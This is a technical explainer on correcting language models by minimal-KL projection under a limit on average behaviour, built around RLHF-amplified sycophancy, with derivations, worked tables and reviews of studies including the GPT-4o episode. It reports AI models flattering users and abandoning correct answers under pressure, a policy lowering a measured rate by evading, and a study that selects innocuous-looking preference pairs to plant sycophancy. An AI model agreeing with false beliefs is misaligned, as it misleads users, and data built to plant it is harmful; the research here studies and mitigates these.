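# Enforcing behavioral constraints on language models by minimal-divergence projection

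## Policies, divergence and limits on average behavior

Minimal-divergence projection corrects a trained language model that shows an unwanted behavior too often. The developer sets a limit on the average rate of the behavior, then replaces the model with the closest one that respects the limit. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Survey statisticians make the same calculation, called raking, when they reweight respondents to match a census. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, set limits of this kind on language models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, applied them to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. Sycophancy is a natural test case because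 training meant to improve a chatbot often makes it more sycophantic.

### Policies and preference training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. For each prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible responses y. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. When a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question, each answer is a sample from its policy.

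Preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of the later rounds of a chatbot's training. It starts from a policy called the base model and produces the trained policy. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r(x,y) that accounts for their choices. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, the probability that people prefer y to y′ is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x,y) − r(x,y′). People should therefore prefer a response that scores one point higher in about 73% of comparisons.

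The developer next trains the policy to score well without moving too far from the base model. For each prompt, the quantity to maximize is

average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The KL coefficient β sets the price of divergence: a large β keeps the policy near the base model, and a small one lets the reward dominate. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of this coefficient, so a reader comparing formulas has to replace their β with 1/β.) If one could choose the distribution freely, the single best choice would be

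π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Statisticians call this operation an exponential tilt.

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how wide it is. Take three possible responses, invented rewards, and β = 1:

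| Response | Base probability | Reward | Base × exp(reward) | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the claim, gives the width | 0.50 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 |
| Gives the width, passes over the claim | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 |
| Confirms the claim, gives the width | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 |

The products sum to 3.137, and dividing by that sum gives the last column. Agreement with the false claim rises from 20% to 47%. It would rise to only 33% with β = 2, and to 73% with β = 0.5. The correction becomes less likely even though its reward is above the base model's average of 0.9. To gain probability, a response needs a reward above β · log Z, which is 1.14 here, and the agreeing response's high reward raises that threshold.

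*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the formula to work in control theory from the mid-2000s and observes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. In practice, training only approximates it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that PPO approaches the optimum by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and updating the network, while DPO uses the formula to train on preferences without an explicit reward.

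### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions p and q over the same responses,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. Natural logarithms give the result in units called nats. In the Great Wall example, the log-ratios of trained to base probability are −0.143 for the correction, −1.143 for the evasion and 0.857 for the agreement. Weighting them by the trained probabilities gives 0.232 nats. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

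That last property explains why the tilted policy is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, for any policy π, the training objective equals β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from the tilted policy. Every other policy therefore falls short of the maximum, β · log Z, by β times its divergence. In the example, the maximum is log 3.137, or 1.143. The base model has an average reward of 0.9 and no penalty. A policy that always confirms the user's claim has a reward of 2 but a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.609, which leaves 0.391, less than the base model achieves without training.

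The order of the arguments matters because the first distribution sets the weight of each response in the average. KL(π ‖ π_base) is large when π often produces responses that the base model almost never would. Responses that π has dropped carry no weight, so the divergence can stay small even when the base model produces them fairly often. Take a policy that never agrees with the Great Wall claim and splits its probability between correction and evasion in the base model's proportions, 0.625 to 0.375. Its divergence from the base model is log(1/0.8), or only 0.223 nats. In the opposite order the divergence is infinite, because the base model gives 20% of its probability to a response that the other policy rules out. Writing out the arguments is safer than naming the order, because papers disagree about which one to call "forward". Khalifa and colleagues use that name when the chosen policy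 comes first and the reference second, while *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls the same order "reverse".

KL divergence is also only one way to measure closeness. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) compares it with Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability moves between outcomes and how far apart those outcomes are. The paper's example, from the theory of image-generating models, starts with a distribution that has two peaks and a reward that favors one of them. Under KL divergence the peaks stay in place and change size, while under Wasserstein distance probability moves toward higher reward. Applied to a language model, the KL version only makes existing responses more or less frequent, so it cannot produce a good correction that the model had no chance of writing.

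### Limits on averages, and bans

A moment constraint limits the average of some measured quantity over a policy's responses (statisticians call such an average a "moment"). Khalifa and colleagues give the example of a model that must write only about sports and must mention a female character in half of its texts. The requirement about female characters applies to the whole distribution, so no individual text can break it. The sports requirement bans every text on another subject. It is also a moment constraint, because it requires a yes-or-no score to average exactly 1, the maximum, which is possible only if every response with positive probability scores 1.

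To get the closest policy that obeys a ban, one deletes the forbidden responses and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as in the 0.625 and 0.375 above. A limit short of a ban changes the model less. The trained policy in the example agrees 47% of the time. Banning agreement completely requires a divergence of 0.64 nats, whereas reducing it to 20% requires 0.16. A ban is also awkward to train toward. Dymetman points out that an ordinary language model gives every response some probability, so its divergence from a policy with outright zeros is infinite. As a training objective, that divergence is the same for a model that breaks the rule once in a million responses as for one that breaks it every time.

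Another advantage of stating a rate, rather than adjusting β until the model seems to behave, is that a rate means the same thing for every base model, whereas the effect of a given β depends on how the base model already behaves. In Dymetman's calculation, a developer who rewards valid outputs and wants 90% of outputs to be valid needs β = 0.23 if the base model manages 10%, β = 0.45 if it manages 50%, and no tilt if it already manages 90%.

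Nobody can check a limit on average behavior by reading a single transcript. Checking it requires a sample, which gives an estimate with a margin of error. The average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. A policy that must keep average agreement to 20% across ten prompts can comply by agreeing 20% of the time on each, or by always agreeing on two and never on the other eight.

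### Sycophancy and the no-increase constraint

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" loosely. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) find it applied to agreement with false claims, to excessive praise and to withheld criticism, and they warn that results on one of these may not carry over to another. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of agreement with stated, checkable beliefs miss a broader "social" form, in which a model protects the user's self-image. This broader form is common: in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) find that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the queries involved deception or illegality.

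Shapira and colleagues use the narrow sense of sycophancy, which is easier to put into a formula. They consider false-belief prompts, in which the user states or implies something false. For example, a user may declare climate change a hoax, or imply it by asking why all the experts lie about it. The agreement indicator A(x,y) is 1 if the response endorses the user's belief and 0 if it does not. A policy's sycophancy is the average of A over false-belief prompts and the policy's responses to them. The definition needs the restriction to false beliefs because A does not depend on whether the belief is true, and endorsing a true belief is usually desirable. The definition is also meant to exclude errors that a model would make without any cue from the user, which are failures of competence.

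The no-increase constraint, which Shapira and colleagues call "no-amplification", requires that the corrected policy agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model does:

average of A under π ≤ average of A under π_base

The constraint has two versions, one that holds on every false-belief prompt separately and one that holds only on average across them. In the Great Wall example, the limit is 20%, and the trained policy exceeds it. The corrected policy is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the trained policy among all policies that comply. It is another exponential tilt, this time against agreement. The constraint blocks only the increase in sycophancy that preference training caused and leaves in place whatever sycophancy the base model already had.

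### Projecting outputs and projecting weights

A projection picks the nearest point in a permitted set. In the method described so far, the points are distributions over responses. Several safety methods with similar names solve a different problem by projecting a model's weights, the numbers inside the network. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each weight update during fine-tuning by a fixed matrix, chosen so that the update does not change the model's outputs on a set of harmful prompts. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) looks for the "closest safe update". It measures closeness by the sum of squared differences between weights, and treats an update as safe if it stays near directions that separate an aligned model from its unaligned predecessor.

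Closeness in weights does not determine how often a model behaves a certain way. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two models on data that included 5% unsafe examples and then compared several repairs. SafeLoRA, an earlier method that projects weights outright onto the safe directions, cut the success rate of harmful requests from 49% to 4% on Gemma-3-4B-it. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the rate was 62% with SafeLoRA and 61% with no repair. Their own softer version brought the rate below 2% on both models, but they had to measure this too, because the calculation does not include the rate.

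Projection of outputs has the opposite gap, because it specifies the rate exactly but leaves open whether any network can produce the resulting distribution. Dymetman gives a small example with sequences of three tokens, which are valid when the first token matches the last. The ideal policy spreads its probability over all nine valid sequences. He trained a model that conditioned only on the previous token and so could not represent that policy. With β = 0.1, the model put 97% of its probability on a single valid sequence, so its validity rate was high but it had lost nearly all of its variety.

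A policy can also meet a limit on sycophancy without fixing the fault. It can bring its average A down to the limit by correcting users or changing the subject more often, and the indicator scores both the same. In practice a classifier or another model has to estimate A, and it can miss polite acquiescence. When does moving a model to the nearest policy that meets such a limit remove the failure, and when does it only lower the measured rate?

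## Finding out whether training raised the behavior

A no-increase constraint does nothing unless preference training made the behavior more common, so the first step is to compare the behavior's rate before and after training. The result can differ even between similar models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked two open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then challenged their correct answers in eleven different ways ("Are you sure?", "I think you are wrong"). Before preference training, OLMo-3-7B switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time and Tülu-3-8B 11.4% of the time. Afterward, OLMo's rate was 31.6% and Tülu's was 7.0%, so the constraint would have a large increase to correct in OLMo and none in Tülu.

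### The change as a covariance

Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for the size and direction of the change. Let g(x,y) be any bounded measurement of a response, such as the agreement indicator. The trained policy multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so its average of g equals the base model's average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Since Z is itself the base model's average of exp(r/β), subtracting the base average of g leaves

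average of g under π_trained − average of g under π_base = Cov_base(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is positive if responses with a high g also tend to have a high reward weight exp(r/β). The right-hand side depends only on the base model and the reward, so a developer can in principle forecast the change before training.

The formula becomes simpler for a yes-or-no behavior. Let p be the base model's rate of agreement on a prompt, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ the average over all its other responses. Then

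change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if m₁ is smaller. In the Great Wall example with β = 1, p is 0.2, m₁ is 7.389, m₀ is 2.074 and Z is 3.137. Agreement therefore rises by 0.27, from 20% to 47%, as before.

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, which is 3.56 in this example. With the same ratio, a base rate of 1% would become 3.5%, 50% would become 78%, and 99% would become 99.7%. So training barely changes a base model that is already nearly certain. Shapira and colleagues see this as a protection, because the reward has little to amplify if a model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

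Blank and colleagues ran a second set of challenges that named a particular wrong option, such as "No, the answer is B". OLMo gave in 97.5% of the time before preference training and 96.7% after it. On those prompts the model already satisfies a no-increase constraint, even though it fails almost every time.

### Weak and strong optimization

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula reduces to a comparison of average rewards:

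change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing responses − mean reward of the others) / β

The two means in the Great Wall example are 2 and 0.625. At β = 10, the approximation predicts a rise of 2.2 percentage points, and the exact rise is 2.3. At β = 1, it predicts a rise of 22 points, and the exact rise is 27.

With stronger optimization the means can even point in the wrong direction. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while the others usually have a reward of 0 and very occasionally a much higher one. Suppose that the base model agrees half the time and that one in fifty of its other responses earns a reward of 5. The means are then 1 and 0.1, which suggests that agreement will rise. Whether it does depends on β:

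| β | m₁ | m₀ | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.22 | 57% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 3.95 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 441.5 | 2% |

As β shrinks, the one excellent correction in fifty comes to dominate the average. The reversal is welcome here, but the opposite can also happen. If a few agreeing responses score extremely well, a reward that favors correction on average can still produce a more sycophantic model.

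Such responses are also easy to miss. If one in fifty non-agreeing responses is of this kind, a sample of 64 has a 27% chance of containing none. Training also relies on samples, which may never include them, and in that case the exact formula overstates their effect. It is therefore safer to estimate m₁ and m₀ at the β that training will use, and then check the forecast against the trained model.

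Checking with best-of-N selection takes less compute because it requires no training. The base model writes N responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in g is exactly N times the covariance of g with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than the given one. In the Great Wall example, agreement has the highest reward, so the user sees an agreeing response whenever at least one of the N responses agrees. That happens 20% of the time with one response, 59% with four and 97% with sixteen.

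### Annotators who prefer agreement

Optimization amplifies a difference in reward that comes from the annotators' comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that annotators prefer the first to the second. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a non-agreeing one can create a gap in reward between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over these mixed pairs and treat the result as a measure of annotator bias. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward.

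The average log-odds can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they choose agreement over correction 60% of the time for nine-tenths of the agreeing responses, but only 1% of the time for the remaining tenth, which are outrageous. They then choose agreement in 54% of all mixed comparisons, yet the average log-odds is −0.09, because the strong preference against the outrageous responses outweighs the weak preference for the rest. A poorly fitting reward model can also give the reward gap the opposite sign from the annotators' average. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses whose preferences no set of scores can reproduce. The annotators' average is +0.32, while the best-fitting reward has a gap of −0.07. The reward model's scores therefore matter more for a forecast than a count of the annotators' votes.

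Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favor agreement because a supportive answer feels better or because they share the user's misconception. The second reason leads them to conjecture that bias is worst when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, though they do not test this. A dataset balanced between opposing opinions can still teach the model to agree, because annotators may reward agreement both with a prompt that calls climate change a hoax and with one that calls it a catastrophe.

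How strong is the preference in real data? Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses from three public collections of human judgments. They calculated how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

| Type of user claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
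| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation, that people reward flattery and models learn it, is too simple. They warn, however, that a model could learn to agree from examples with valid claims and then agree with invalid ones too. They did not train models on the data to test this.

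The collections differ in too many ways besides authorship to settle the conjecture about it. The figure for invalid claims is large in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and this might support the conjecture. But the figure is much smaller in HH-RLHF, even though its annotators were asked to judge as if they had written the requests.

Replacing the annotators with an AI judge does not guarantee a neutral reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rubrics for values such as empathy and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B on a rubric that emphasized the value and another on a rubric that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the average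 rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the first kind of rubric and 36.9% with the second. This gap grew with optimization, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points, as the theory predicts. Randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions.

### Measuring the tilt in reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement by adding pressure from the user to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user disputed the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar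 for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user disputed an answer.

On most prompts, then, the reward favored correction. The overall rate of sycophancy could still rise or fall, because it depends on the size of each gap and the base model's rate as well as the number of prompts. It could even fall while the model becomes more sycophantic on a third of the prompts, which is a reason to look at the change on each prompt before averaging.

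Shapira and colleagues next divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different model. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favored it and fell on the others. Some of this match was inevitable because the same reward model scored the responses in both steps. The result is still useful because a gap measured on staged responses from one model predicted how the ordinary responses of another would change. They also found that the second model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

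Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction to support the user may also make a response warmer or more assertive, and a reward model may score those qualities highly whatever the response claims. They did not control for length or sentiment, so the measured gap may partly reflect style. Agreement is also not always a failure in their data. For example, one sample prompt asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. A developer can avoid the style problem by sampling from the base model without special instructions and sorting the responses afterwards. That approach needs many more samples when agreement is rare, but it also matches the formula, which refers to the responses the base model gives without such instructions.

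### Agreement from neutral data

Annotator bias cannot explain much of the rise in OLMo, because nobody compared the responses in nearly half of its preference data. The developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write all the preferred responses in that portion and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, write all the rejected ones, reasonably assuming that the large model writes better answers. The large model also gives in to users more often. In the tests by Blank and colleagues, it abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers under pressure, compared with 0.6% for the small one.

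OLMo learned this difference. When Blank and colleagues trained it by DPO on these pairs alone, its rate rose from 12.5% to at least 35%. When they swapped the labels to make the small model's responses the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Swapping the labels is not a good fix, since the resulting model scored 39% on the full set of test questions, down from 56%, partly because it often failed to state an answer within the length limit. Across 15 pairs of writer models, the log ratio of the two writers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

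OLMo's preference data doesn't appear to reward sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 in which a user makes a factual correction, none of which showed the failure. They also had a model judge score every pair using Shapira and colleagues' definition of agreement, and it found agreement in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time. If annotator bias were the only influence, training on this dataset should have made OLMo less sycophantic.

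The covariance formula still holds, because any trained policy is an exponential tilt of its base model with the reward defined as β · log(π_trained/π_base), the implicit reward in DPO. OLMo's implicit reward must therefore favor switching answers under pressure, but the training pairs need not show that preference. DPO teaches a model what distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. When each set has a single author, the model seems to acquire the habits of the preferred responses' author, even in situations that the data never cover. Training OLMo to imitate the preferred responses raised its switching rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, whereas six other methods that contrast good responses with bad ones raised it to between 32% and 45%.

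*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports producing the effect deliberately. The paper used a small model to pick 25,000 preference pairs from 740,000, choosing those in which an instruction to be sycophantic made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The pairs looked unrelated to sycophancy, but training on them with DPO increased it.

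Blank and colleagues studied only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of multiple-choice test, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown. Even so, a clean audit of the preference data is weak evidence that training did no harm, and a developer has to compare the models themselves before and after training. The projection requires only the trained policy and the limit, so a developer can apply it without knowing where the increase came from.

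### The GPT-4o episode

The best-known case of sycophancy after a training change had several causes. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, newer data, and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

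This explanation fits the formula for weak optimization, in which the reward gap of a combined signal is the weighted sum of the separate gaps. Suppose the main signal scores corrections one point higher than agreement, and user ratings score agreement two points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined reward favors correction by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it favors agreement by 0.2 points. These numbers are invented. OpenAI published none of its own, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

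OpenAI's failure to detect the sycophancy before release is better documented. None of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. Its other automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. User approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the update had been partly trained on it. The relevant comparison was also with the previous version of GPT-4o rather than an early base model. A developer who updates a model repeatedly has to decide which earlier version to take the limit from.

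### Rates in late 2026

Sycophancy has outlasted many other known faults of language models. Vladimir Gubailovsky's news report for the Russian outlet TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), describes a Stanford study that reran tests of 50 widely cited quirks on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared from the newer models, but three, including sycophancy, had grown stronger.

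In October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported rates of inappropriate agreement ranging from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average rate was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Putting a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate in every model, by 7 points on average and by as much as 21 points in GPT-4o Mini, even though no training took place between the two measurements. If a developer tests the base model on bare questions and the trained model inside a product that remembers its users, the developer will mistake an effect of the context for an effect of training.

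The rate also depends on the form of pressure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured three older open models and found that when users pushed back without any argument, rates ranged from 0.8% in Gemma-2-9B-it to 38.6% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This was the mildest pressure in the study for Gemma and Mistral, but for Llama it worked about as well as a single stated opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that rates change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that researchers often rely on automated judges without comparing them with human readers. A single headline rate is therefore of little use as a baseline, and both models need to be tested with the same prompts, context and judge.

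They also need a control without pressure, since a model may agree with a false claim only because it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separated gaps in knowledge from sycophancy by testing the models' knowledge as well as whether they agreed with false claims under pressure. Overall failure rates were similar, but the Llama model failed mainly because of gaps in knowledge, the Qwen model mainly because of sycophancy, and the GPT model because of both.

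## The closest policy that meets the limit

A developer who finds that training raised agreement wants a policy that agrees less often but otherwise stays close to the trained one. Shapira and colleagues derive that policy exactly. Consider a false-belief prompt with four possible responses and invented numbers:

| Response | Base probability | exp(r/β) | Trained probability | Corrected probability |
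|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the belief | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.246 | 0.320 |
| Evades the issue | 0.30 | 1.9 | 0.292 | 0.380 |
| Endorses the belief briefly | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| Endorses the belief at length | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.410 | 0.267 |

The training factor exp(r/β) averages 3 over the agreeing responses and 1.5 over the others, so training raises agreement from 30% to 46%. The corrected policy in the last column brings agreement back to 30%.

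### Deriving the tilt

Write c for the limit, which under the no-increase constraint is the base rate. The problem for a single prompt is to

minimize KL(π ‖ π_trained) subject to: average of A under π ≤ c

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns each constraint into a price. Let η ≥ 0 be the price of agreement, and let ν be a second price that makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimize, called the Lagrangian, is then

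Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_trained(y) ) + η · ( Σ π(y) A(y) − c ) + ν · ( Σ π(y) − 1 )

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

log( π(y) / π_trained(y) ) + 1 + η A(y) + ν = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the trained probability times exp(−ηA(y)), times a constant that is the same for every response. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the solution is

π_η(y) = π_trained(y) · exp(−η A(y)) / Z_η

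where Z_η is the average of exp(−ηA) under the trained policy. This is an exponential tilt, like the one that preference training applies, but it pushes against agreement.

For a yes-or-no A, the tilt multiplies the probability of every agreeing response by exp(−η), leaves the others alone, and then rescales everything. It therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(−η). If the trained policy agrees at rate q, the tilt weight that brings the rate down to c is the difference between the two log-odds:

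η = log( q / (1 − q) ) − log( c / (1 − c) )

In the example, the trained odds of agreeing are 6 to 7 and the target odds are 3 to 7. The tilt has to halve the odds, so η is log 2, or 0.693. Halving the probabilities of the agreeing responses leaves a total probability of 0.769, and dividing by that total gives the corrected column. Each agreeing response then has 0.65 times its trained probability, and each of the others has 1.3 times its trained probability. The divergence from the trained policy is 0.3 · log 0.65 + 0.7 · log 1.3, or 0.054 nats.

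Other limits on the same prompt would require these corrections:

| Limit on agreement | η | Divergence from the trained policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.054 |
| 10% | 2.04 | 0.309 |
| 1% | 4.44 | 0.565 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.619 |

The tilt weight η is also the rate at which the divergence increases as the limit tightens. Lowering the limit from 30% to 29% adds about 0.007 nats, which is η times the one-point change. As the limit approaches zero, η grows without bound while the divergence levels off. No finite η achieves a complete ban, but Khalifa and colleagues note that capping such weights at a large finite value gives a good approximation.

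### Why no other policy is closer

Setting derivatives to zero produces a candidate, and a separate argument shows that it is the best one. For any policy π with a finite divergence from the trained policy,

KL(π ‖ π_trained) = KL(π ‖ π_η) + KL(π_η ‖ π_trained) + η · ( average of A under π_η − average of A under π )

The identity follows from writing log(π/π_trained) as log(π/π_η) + log(π_η/π_trained). The second term equals −ηA − log Z_η by the definition of the tilt. Averaging under π gives KL(π ‖ π_trained) = KL(π ‖ π_η) − η E_π[A] − log Z_η, where E_π[A] is the rate of agreement under π. Averaging the second term under π_η gives KL(π_η ‖ π_trained) = −η E_{π_η}[A] − log Z_η. Solving this equation for log Z_η and substituting the result into the previous one gives the identity.

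If η is chosen so that π_η agrees exactly as often as the limit allows, then any complying policy π agrees no more often than π_η, so the last term is zero or positive. (The printed proof by Shapira and colleagues has "nonpositive" here, which must be a slip, since the argument needs the opposite sign.) The first term is also zero or positive, and it is zero only if π is π_η. Every other complying policy is therefore strictly farther from the trained policy than π_η is. The proof doesn't restrict the form of π, so it covers every policy, including those that no tilt could produce.

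One way to comply in the example is to go back to the base model, which is 0.125 nats from the trained policy. The identity splits this into 0.071 nats between the base model and the corrected policy and 0.054 nats between the corrected policy and the trained one. The identity's third term is zero because the base model is exactly at the limit. A policy that never agrees but keeps the trained policy's ratio of correction to evasion is 0.619 nats from the trained policy, and the three terms are then 0.357, 0.054 and 0.208.

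When the last term vanishes, the identity looks like Pythagoras's theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths and a right angle at the corrected policy. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, developed this view of the problem as projection onto a convex set, without Lagrange multipliers. A set of policies is convex if any mixture of two members is also a member. The policies that meet a limit on an average form a convex set, because a mixture of two policies that each agree at most 30% of the time also agrees at most 30% of the time. For convex sets, the equation becomes an inequality, in which the direct divergence is at least the sum of the two divergences that go through the corrected policy. *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019) gives the general form. Dymetman derives both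 the equality and the formula for reward maximization from a single identity and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

The proof also works in reverse. For any positive η, the tilted policy is the closest one that meets a limit equal to its own rate of agreement. A penalty that a developer picks by trial and error is therefore also a minimal correction, provided that training reaches the optimum, even though the developer did not choose the limit in advance. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (Helcig and Jaggi, 2026) applies the same fact to generating several responses in parallel. Its sampler makes each token less likely the more often the other responses have already used it in the same position. For a given amount of overlap with the other responses, this changes the model's token probabilities as little as possible.

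### Limits already met and limits out of reach

If the trained policy already meets the limit, the projection leaves it unchanged and η is zero, because the policy's divergence from itself is zero. This depends on the limit being an upper bound. Tülu, for example, gave in to pressure less often after preference training than before it. A constraint that required its rate to equal the base model's would need a negative η and would make Tülu give in more often.

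If the trained policy breaks the limit, a solution exists as long as the policy gives some probability to responses that score below the limit. As η rises, the tilted policy's average A falls at a rate equal to the variance of A, so it keeps falling and crosses the limit exactly once. For a yes-or-no A and a limit between 0 and 1, the trained policy only needs to have some chance of not agreeing. In theory, the no-increase constraint meets this requirement automatically. If the base model agrees only sometimes, so does any tilt of it. If the base model always agrees, every policy satisfies the constraint, and if it never agrees, neither does the trained policy.

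A closest distribution may not exist when the set of outcomes is infinite. *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models* (2021) explains that Csiszar's general theory then guarantees only a "generalized" projection, which has the exponential form but may lie outside the permitted set. The paper gives a condition that ensures it lies inside. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so this problem does not arise.

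The closest policy that meets the limit may exist and still be of little practical use. Suppose the trained policy agrees 99.99% of the time on some prompt and the limit is 50%. The tilt makes every non-agreeing response 5,000 times as likely, whatever it contains. If those rare responses are mostly garbled text, nearly half of the corrected policy's output will be garbled, and users will be no better informed even though the policy meets the limit.

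### The correction as a penalty on the reward

A developer can train toward the corrected policy by running preference training again from the base model with the limit in force. This gives the same result as projecting the trained policy, because any policy falls short of the maximum of the preference-training objective by β times its divergence from the trained policy. Among the policies that meet the limit, the closest one therefore also has the highest objective. The equivalence assumes that the trained policy is the exact optimum. Training usually stops short of that optimum, and then projecting the resulting model and repeating the training with the limit can lead to different policies.

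Substituting the formula for the trained policy into the tilt gives

π_corrected(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp( (r(y) − λ A(y)) / β ), with λ = βη

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". This is what ordinary preference training produces when the reward is r − λA. The developer only has to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief. On prompts where the user's belief is true, the reward stays as it was.

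Shapira and colleagues also give the penalty weight in closed form. Since preference training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the two groups' average exp(r/β), returning to the base rate means undoing exactly this multiplication:

λ = max( 0, β · log( m₁ / m₀ ) )

In the example the ratio is 2, so λ is 0.069 if β is 0.1 and 0.69 if β is 1.

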